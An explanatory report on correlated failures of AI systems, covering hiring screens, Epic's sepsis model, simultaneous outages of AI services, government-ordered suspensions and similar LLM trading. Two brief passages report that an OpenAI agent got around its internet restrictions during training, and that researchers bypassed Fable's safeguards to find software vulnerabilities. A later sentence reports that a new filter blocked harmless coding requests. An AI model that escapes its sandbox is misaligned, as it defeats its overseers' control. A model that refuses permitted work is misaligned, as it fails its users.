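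The résumé ratings in Kim and colleagues' study have a milder version of this fault. Kim and colleagues calculate each model's error by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating, so anything odd in the human rating affects every model's error.

Other evidence suggests that errors in the answer keys don't fully explain the shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions asking for rough numerical estimates, and the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models, so the cause is more likely a common source of knowledge, or something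 in the questions, than the company that made the model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied LLMs that judge other systems' output, much as the insurer's second agent does. Across ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21. Under the variance formula for correlated errors, the ten judges provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better when the judges were treated as independent, but not when their shared errors were taken into account. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, notes that when similar models fail in the same way, their agreement can be mistaken for corroboration.

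### From exam questions to real work

How correlated models' mistakes appear depends on how much agreement we would expect by chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) compares models' agreement with several baselines and finds that much of the apparent correlation disappears after accounting for the difficulty of each question. If a question is so hard that almost any model would miss it, two models both missing it is little evidence that their errors are related.

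A firm that relies on two models is still exposed when both make the same mistake, whatever the cause. Knight and Leveson made this point about their 27 programs. The cause does matter when the firm looks for a remedy. If the models share a faulty component, replacing one may help. If the cases are hard for every model on the market, another vendor will probably add little, and the firm needs a person or a different kind of evidence for those cases.

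A correlation measured on a benchmark may not hold in a deployed task, because it also depends on how many of the inputs are hard. Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over the inputs that a system actually receives. In the earlier example, 10% of claims were hard and the two assistants' errors correlated at 0.30. If the same two assistants work for an insurer whose claims are only 2% hard, they are both wrong on about 0.35% of claims and the correlation is 0.18. A benchmark of deliberately difficult questions could therefore overstate how often two models will fail together in routine work. It could also understate how often they will do so if the deployed task contains a type of case that the benchmark left out.

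The way vendors deploy LLMs also affects whether their products make the same mistakes. Two vendors may give different LLMs the same out-of-date policy document, and both assistants will then refuse the same valid claims. Products built on the same LLM can also make different mistakes because their vendors gave it different instructions and records. Studies that compare models on public questions, without any vendor's documents or instructions, don't measure either effect.

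All the LLM studies above used questions, résumés or forecasts with reference answers. Their results make it a poor assumption that models from different companies err independently, but they don't provide a single correlation that a bank or hospital could use in its own risk calculations. To estimate one, it would need to run both systems on its own past cases and count those where both were wrong. Even then, a lender could count only the applicants it accepted, because it wouldn't know whether the others would have repaid.

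## What goes wrong when many organisations use one vendor's prediction model?

A firm can check a model against its own past cases, but only the vendor can see its models' results for the same people at other firms. Vendors rarely share these records with outsiders.

The hiring software vendor pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto the research. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

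### How pymetrics screened applicants

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications scored too low to be recommended. Employers could ignore the advice, but a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "not recommended" as a rejection.

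An applicant's results at different employers could be alike for two reasons. First, some employers shared a model. 42 models served positions at more than one company, and an applicant to two such positions got the same score for both. Very few people were in that situation. Far more were affected by the second reason, which is that pymetrics stored game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. If someone played badly once, that result was used for every pymetrics employer she applied to in that period, and models that weighted the games similarly would all give her a lower score.

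### Rejected everywhere

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. To judge whether these figures are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often every position would reject the same applicant if the decisions were independent. They multiplied the positions' actual rejection rates, as if a different person had applied to each one. For example, if three positions reject 40%, 50% and 30% of their applicants, all three would reject the same person 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3).

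If decisions were independent and rejection rates were between 42% and 50%, roughly the range the paper reports, 3% to 6% of people who applied four times would be rejected every time, as would 0.1% or fewer of those who applied ten times. The observed rates were higher than the paper's more exact baseline at every number of applications. The observed figure for four applications is more reliable than the one for ten because it represents about 3,600 people out of 35,712. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% who were rejected every time are about 21 people.

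Applicants differ in strength, though, so firms can reject the same people more often than independence predicts even without a shared vendor. Suppose each firm has a 25% chance of rejecting any strong applicant and a 65% chance of rejecting any weak one, and half the applicants are weak. The average rejection rate is 45%, and if decisions were independent across all applicants, four firms would all reject 4% of them. Without a shared vendor, they would still all reject about 9%, because weak applicants are more likely to be rejected by every firm, like the hard inputs Eckhardt and Lee describe. The same example gives only 0.7% for ten applications, so applicants would have to differ more than this to explain both observed figures. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of how good the applicants were, and acknowledge that this affects their finding about repeated rejection.

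Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues grouped the applications that shared a name and other characteristics, treating each group as one applicant. They found rejection rates close to what they would expect if the companies decided independently. Among 318 such applicants with four applications each, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with an expected 33.3%. However, the economists had deliberately made the résumés equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for the companies to agree on. Some of the companies probably also used screening software. The comparison therefore confirms that the baseline works when applicants are alike, but it doesn't show how much of the bunching at pymetrics came from sharing a vendor.

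A simulation tested another explanation, that people were applying only to jobs that did not suit them. The models always give the same answer for the same game results, so pymetrics could score people for jobs they had never applied for. It ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. No one was rejected by every model, and the person with the fewest recommendations got 52, or 11%.

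Nobody applies to 495 kinds of job, so Bommasani and colleagues also ran a more realistic analysis. For each person, they started with the models that had actually scored that person and added every model that had scored at least one other applicant to the same jobs. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. It took 25 draws to bring the share of people rejected by every model drawn below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. Some people could still be rejected every time after 25 draws. If the draws came from all 495 models, the person with 52 recommendations would have about a 6% chance of this. Even a recommended applicant must still get past a human recruiter.

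The study covers one vendor and game-based models that predate the spread of LLMs, so its numbers may not apply to software that reads résumés. It also doesn't include data on who was eventually hired.

### How an average hid unequal treatment

American regulators look for "adverse impact", where an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. These rates pass the test, as did those in pymetrics' own published research.

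However, the law applies the test to each job, and an average across 156 employers doesn't show how the model treats applicants for one employer's jobs. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the study's authors, the economist Sarah Bana gives the example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. If the model recommends 80% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs, and each group applies in equal numbers to both, then both groups have an overall rate of 65%, but the Black rate in finance is only five-eighths of the white rate.

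Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 10.6% of positions, and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. Popular positions were overrepresented among these, so 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' went to positions that disadvantaged their group. These figures cover only the two-fifths of applicants who stated their race. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The study does not establish what caused the adverse impact, though Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games is a proxy for race.

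An employer that asked for proof of fairness could therefore have received an accurate audit that gave it no information about the model it had bought. New York City requires audits of hiring software, and its official guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the worked example in that guidance appears to combine all the employers' data.

### Would varied algorithms leave fewer people without work?

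If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whichever software the employers use. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) base their defence of shared algorithms on this fact in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that even if every firm uses the same ranking, rejection by one does not mean rejection by all, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up may get the next job. Raghavan also co-wrote the earlier proof that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of a group's decisions.

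Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 chooses first. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

A shared algorithm can rank A, B and C in six ways. C goes without a job only when ranked last, which happens in two of these (A, B, C and B, A, C), or one-third of the rankings.

With separate algorithms, each firm has six possible rankings, which makes 36 pairs. C goes without in either of these cases:

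- Firm 1 puts A first (2 of its 6 rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (3 of its 6), which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 puts B first (2 rankings) and Firm 2 puts A above C (3 rankings), which gives another 6.

That is 12 out of 36, again one-third. Separate algorithms can even leave out someone whom both firms rank second. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, the firms hire A and B, leaving out C. If the firms shared a ranking, they would always hire the second-ranked candidate.

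Critics of shared algorithms often assume a fixed pass mark, which gives an applicant several chances to pass when employers use different algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if everyone who passes gets a job, the critics are assuming that there are more jobs when algorithms vary. The same reply applies to the résumé simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which a variety of models left fewer applicants without an interview. Spreading interviews among more applicants does not create more vacancies.

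The argument is sound within its limits, and it rules out the common inference from the pymetrics results that varied software would have found jobs for the 10% who failed at all four positions. Some of them might have been hired, but mostly in place of other applicants.

It still matters who those applicants are. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the two arrangements will probably leave different people without work, but argue that nobody has shown that a shared algorithm makes a worse choice about who loses out, or repeats that choice more often. In one example, Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so B goes without. A year later both firms have reversed their rankings, and B goes without again. With a shared algorithm, a change in who comes last always changes who loses out. They add that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance.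 That description fits pymetrics poorly, because the company scored people on supposedly stable traits and kept the results for 330 days.

Researchers also disagree about whether a hearing has value in itself. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and co-author of the pymetrics study, holds that an applicant has a chance at a job only if a person considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. They concede that an interview can give practice and confidence, but think being shortlisted does little good if the applicant never hears of it and doesn't get the job.

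The pymetrics study gives some support to the argument that discrimination is easier to find in one algorithm than in dozens. It examined 1,746 positions from a single set of records, but this was possible only because the vendor agreed to share them.

### Where places are not fixed

The defence weakens when one person's rejection does not free a place for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every festival can honour the same actor. They treat lending as roughly similar to hiring, because lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

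The number of loans a bank makes seems fairly flexible. A bank that approves everyone above a certain credit score will lend less if the model wrongly scores people too low, and it can put the money into bonds instead. Suppose four banks each refuse 5% of sound borrowers by mistake. If they share a model, 5% of sound borrowers cannot get a loan from any of them. If their mistakes were independent, only about 1 in 160,000 would be refused by all four. Real banks would fall somewhere between the two, but the harm to the people they wrongly refuse is not offset by a gain to someone else.

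Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work. Medicine fits their model even less well, because when software misses a sick patient in one hospital, no patient elsewhere benefits.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that used those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

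*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

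At the usual alert setting, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 190 patients, including 23 of those 70, and miss the other 47. Doctors and nurses also look for sepsis, so they may still diagnose some of the patients the model misses.

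Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis, based only on billing codes, imprecise and of little use to doctors. The model also took antibiotics into account. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by relying on their judgement instead of anticipating it.

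Later studies found that the model's accuracy varied greatly between hospitals, so its problems did not affect them all equally. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between their results.

COVID-19 affected many hospitals using the same sepsis model at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra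 alerts may have been right because the remaining patients were sicker, but nurses still had to deal with them when they had little time to spare.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different type of model and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on about 227,000 patient visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

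| AUC | Original model | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own tests | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2021 validation | 0.63 | not yet released |
| Three studies combined | 0.65 | not covered |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

The new version did better at all four, and this time the independent results agreed with Epic's. The results may slightly overstate its performance. The study counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to do both. The comparison also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at one site.

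False alarms remain common. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for every true one, even though the model had a respectable AUC of 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once.

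The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could therefore miss far more patients than it expected, or give its nurses too many alerts to handle. Neither version's validation measured whether the model saved lives.

A vendor can improve a shared model once for all its customers, but they benefit only if they install the new version. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 health care organisations, some of which run several hospitals, were still using the original.

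## What has happened when AI services stopped working?

Outside researchers took about three years to show how many sepsis cases Epic's original model missed. By contrast, users notice within minutes when an AI service stops working, but the cause can remain unclear for much longer.

### The disruption of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok began to fail within 80 minutes of one another. The three services belong to competitors: OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three services to go down at once.

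| Service | Trouble began (Pacific Time) | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | about 10:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error |

The times for Claude come from a copy of Anthropic's status log, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Anthropic's engineers identified the cause within 15 minutes but needed about two and a half hours to deal with it. The failure affected seven of the company's larger models. The log does not list the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models as affected, so customers whose software could switch to one of them may have been able to keep working.

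Sources disagree most about the timing of OpenAI's outage. The company said the routing error began at around 7:43 and that it put a fix in place at around 8:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). A copy of its status log, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), starts at 7:58, records a fix at 8:50 and ends at 9:55. Xinhua mentions a second period of errors, which may explain the later times. The log is better evidence of when the outage ended than ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, which gives 9:15.

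Only Grok's outage has an established cause, and that cause is known only in broad terms. SpaceXAI blamed the Memphis outage and apologised to its customers and to "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers. It did not name the partners or say what had gone wrong in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

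Anthropic is probably one of those partners. In May it agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres in Memphis. Claude and Grok also failed within minutes of each other, and Anthropic's phrase "an infrastructure issue" could describe an outage at a data centre it rents. But Anthropic also runs Claude on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it had not confirmed a link when Engadget published its report. Claude recovered about 45 minutes before Grok, which could mean that Anthropic moved work to other data centres after a shared failure, or that the two services had separate faults.

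The evidence for a link to ChatGPT is weaker. ITPro reports a theory, popular on social media, that users who couldn't reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This would be the kind of cascade described earlier, in which customers switch providers. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can happen without extra traffic. Figures for ChatGPT's traffic between 6:30 and 7:43 would largely settle the question.

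Google's Gemini was less affected that morning. Complaints about it rose, but Google confirmed only a partial fault affecting newly created API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use a model), according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Developers leaving another provider would need new keys, so this fault might be a result of the same rush. It might equally be a coincidence, and if there were enough displaced users to bring down ChatGPT, it is a little surprising that Gemini had only a partial fault.

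The most obvious common causes don't seem to apply. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were normal. OpenAI later marked its incident page "Write-up published", but the page gives no cause. A common cause in Memphis may therefore have combined with a cascade to ChatGPT, or two or three unrelated faults may have overlapped.

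The disruption also affected companies that don't run large data centres. Cursor, which makes a coding tool that uses models from several providers, blamed its problems that morning on Grok and Claude. Using several models gives such a tool some protection, but much less when two of them fail together.

### What counts of complaints can show

Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT on 3 September, the most for that service in over a year. On Pulsetic, a smaller monitoring service, reports about ChatGPT and Codex peaked at 11 an hour, while those about Claude peaked at 185. Each count depends heavily on who uses the website, so neither shows which outage was worse.

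Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, analysed 3.72 million American reports of problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the Amazon and Microsoft clouds from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a day as a "high-signal disruption day" if a service received more than ten times its own median daily number of reports over the whole period. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives a total for the four AI services of six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

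The 51 days are out of a possible 360 (four services over 90 days), because two services disrupted on the same date count as two days. The three services other than Claude had 12 disrupted days in total, up from at most six a year earlier. That is still a substantial increase, but far smaller than the increase in the headline figures.

Claude's 39 high-signal days partly reflect how Ookla set the threshold, which was ten times a service's median daily reports. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude until mid-July 2025, when reports became steady as more people used it. If the roughly 195 days before then were all quieter than the rest of the 471 days, the median falls among the quietest 15% of the later days. Ten times that median is a low threshold for a service with a fast-growing audience. ChatGPT already had a large audience, so its threshold was much higher. It had only two high-signal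 days that quarter, but it accounted for four of the five largest AI disruptions in the data, including one with about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

Claude had real failures in that quarter. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes an outage on 26 and 27 March to a network fault that disrupted communication between parts of the company's system. The outage lasted nearly ten hours and ended after engineers moved the work to healthy machines. But the data don't include the share of requests that failed, which is needed to separate the effect of more failures from the effect of more people to notice them.

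Complaints can show that something has gone wrong before the company admits it, and a sudden spike usually means that many people have hit a problem at the same time. But complaints don't show where the fault is. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) notes that what users experience as a failed AI service may be a fault in the app, the login system, the cloud or the routing of traffic. In October 2025, for example, failures in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds also disrupted AI services. Complaints probably understate failures in software that calls a model through an API, because programs don't report their errors to Downdetector. They are even less useful for detecting wrong answers that look normal.

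OpenAI's incident reports give more detail about causes. OpenAI (2026) explains that maintenance at one of its infrastructure providers went wrong on 23 July 2026 and disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second disruption, which lasted until the afternoon. In another incident, users had trouble logging in because OpenAI had changed its routing settings in a way that didn't work with the version of an internal service it was running. In a third, cloud maintenance took a database out of use, and the remaining databases in the region couldn't handle the load.

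These three faults were all in the networks, databases and login systems around the language models, not in the models themselves. Ordinary online services also fail in these places.

### The outages of November 2026

Outages in the same week can also be unrelated. In the United States in mid-November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide, in its longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft's Outlook email service failed, some JPMorgan Chase customers couldn't use their accounts, and United Airlines briefly held its departures. Many people online blamed AI agents for the failures.

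Walker (2026) collected the explanations in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. Chase said a bug in its own software had delayed transactions with other banks. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Microsoft cited a months-old bug combined with heavier traffic and reduced capacity. United said only that it had a technology problem. Experts told Walker that the failures did not appear to involve hacking. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said the incidents had very little in common and compared them to the cascading failures that computer systems have had for decades.

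The numbers are also a reason for caution. Downdetector received nearly six million American reports in the week to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, but there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

Clusters like this are more common than people tend to expect. If three unrelated outages fall at random in a 30-day period, all three will occur within seven days of one another about 14% of the time. In Ookla's figures for 90 days in early 2026, Claude had 39 high-signal days and ChatGPT had two. Even if their problems were unrelated, there was a 68% chance that at least one of ChatGPT's two days would also be one of Claude's. A shared date is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Failures that start within minutes of each other, as Claude's and Grok's did on 3 September, are much better evidence.

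AI may still have contributed indirectly in November. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, cites a report in which experts blame most of the failures on attempts to fix vulnerabilities that AI had found. AI models can now find weaknesses in software very quickly, so organisations are hurrying to repair theirs before attackers exploit them, and hurried repairs can cause failures. The failures would then have a common cause even if the organisations shared no faulty component, because the same pressure would make each of them more likely to fail in the same period.

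The explanation fits some cases better than others. A rushed repair could have caused the bug at Chase, but Microsoft's bug had been there for months, and the FAA's trouble involved old equipment. Testing the theory would require each organisation to disclose which change, if any, set off its failure. Mathis also quotes a columnist who concluded that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence", which is still a reasonable reading of the public evidence.

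### One update and one power cut

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. The update made Falcon look up a 21st item in a list of 20, and the resulting memory error crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was large despite that small share because the machines included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

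CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the machines that had already installed it. The repair only required deleting one file, but technicians often had to do this one machine at a time, because a computer that can't start can't download a repair. A fault shared by many machines may therefore take days to clear up, even if it needs only one diagnosis.

Some customers had kept an older version of Falcon to avoid new bugs. This did not protect them, because CrowdStrike sent this type of update to every version at once. The company has since started releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault should show up on a small number of machines first.

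The fault was an ordinary programming error and did not involve an AI model's prediction. But an AI provider can also change its product for all its customers at once, and they may have less control than CrowdStrike's customers did. A firm that uses a model through an API can return to the previous version only if the provider keeps that version running.

A fleet of identical systems can also fail together when nobody has changed them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out many traffic lights. Some of the city's driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions where the lights were out and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

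Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and said they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. A single broken light creates few such requests, but during the power cut many cars sent them at the same time. Staff fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for replies.

Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Each check was sensible for a single car, and testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, which was that too few people were available to answer. An organisation whose AI agents pass difficult cases to human staff could face the same problem. Difficult cases normally arrive a few at a time, but a storm, a change in the law or a faulty document template could produce thousands on the same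 morning.

### When a service stops because someone decides to stop it

Customers can also lose an AI service when nothing is broken. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and it took effect immediately.

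Every customer lost both models, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. All its other models stayed available. Customers who bought Fable through another company lost access too. Amazon's cloud told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). A firm that uses two clouds can keep using a model if one cloud fails, but not if the developer withdraws the model from both.

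The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a weakness this narrow did not justify recalling a widely used product. The company added a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Fable returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after 19 days, and Anthropic said the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible. Mythos had only been available to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and some American organisations got it back after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable came back slightly changed, with a new filter that blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. The system passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A firm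 that had tested Fable on its own work in June would have had reason to test it again in July.

The damage was probably limited because Anthropic had released Fable only three days before the order. Few organisations could have built important work around it in that time, and most had used an older model the week before. An order against a model that firms had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive. The Department of Commerce said it could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

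A government can affect several providers at once. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. Nobody lost an existing service, but customers hoping to replace Fable with OpenAI's newest model might have had to wait for that too. Organisations outside the United States that use models from two American companies are still exposed to the decisions of one government.

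OpenAI's pause in September 2026 mainly affected its own work. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) describes the decision as a halt to development, and customers do not appear to have lost any product, including agents that use tools. Their main loss would be a delay to future models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

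A provider may also withdraw its service for commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor's users would keep the tool and its models from other companies. They would have about 11 weeks to prepare, while Fable's users had almost no warning. But Cursor would have to rely more on its remaining models, including Claude and Grok, which failed together six days after the announcement.

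## Could AI systems unsettle financial markets by acting alike?

Financial markets could run into trouble even if every AI system keeps working, because prices depend on the combined actions of traders. If many traders use similar models to read the same news, they may all sell at once, even though each sale looks sensible on its own.

### How similar decisions move prices

Suppose 100 traders receive bad news about a company. If 50 sell because the news worries them and 50 buy because the share looks cheap, their orders cancel out. If all 100 sell, the price falls until someone else is willing to buy.

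The fall can then cause more selling, because trading models often use recent prices as an input. Suppose the news cuts the price by 1%, and the models respond to every fall by selling enough to push the price down by half as much again. The successive falls are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to about 2%. In general,

total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

where k is the size of each further fall as a share of the one before. If k is 0.8, the total is 5%. If k reaches 1, the selling does not die out by itself, and the price keeps falling until outside buyers step in or the exchange halts trading. When traders respond differently to a falling price, some of them buy and k stays small. It grows as more of them use models that respond in the same way.

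Lenders can create a similar loop. If several banks use models that lower the credit scores of the same builders, those builders cannot renew their loans and some default. The defaults enter the banks' data, and the models then lower the scores of more builders.

However, a bank run doesn't require similar models. Even people who think quite differently from one another can start one, because a depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw first. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) studies coordination failures among simulated LLM agents, but it describes its settings as stylised and warns that the results are not forecasts of real crises.

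The usual precedent is the flash crash of 2010. According to Ross and colleagues, algorithms with similar rules of thumb began acting in unison and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Those algorithms were much simpler than LLMs, so automated traders evidently don't need sophisticated reasoning to act alike. Prices recovered quickly, which limited the damage. A fall that lasted for weeks could have bankrupted firms that had borrowed against their shares.

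### What seven models had in common

Ross and colleagues tested whether LLMs from different companies trade alike. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its orders.

If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, any sensible trader buys, and this kind of agreement moves the price towards the right level. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that response from its orders. They then measured how closely what remained of the orders was correlated for each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models.

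The correlation was higher for pairs of models with higher average scores on general capability tests. Whether both models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Together, the two factors explained 48% of the variation between pairs with one measure of capability and 58% with another.

The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and the variance of the average remainder could not fall below 0.010 however many models traded. These figures imply an average correlation of just under 0.5 between models. Under the variance formula for correlated errors, averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones.

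The remainders are not necessarily mistakes, though. If two models both buy a little less when analysts are gloomy, the method counts this as correlated behaviour, although, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, it may be a reasonable response to the information. The floor measures how much of the models' trading would not cancel out. Whether that trading does harm depends on whether the shared response is right.

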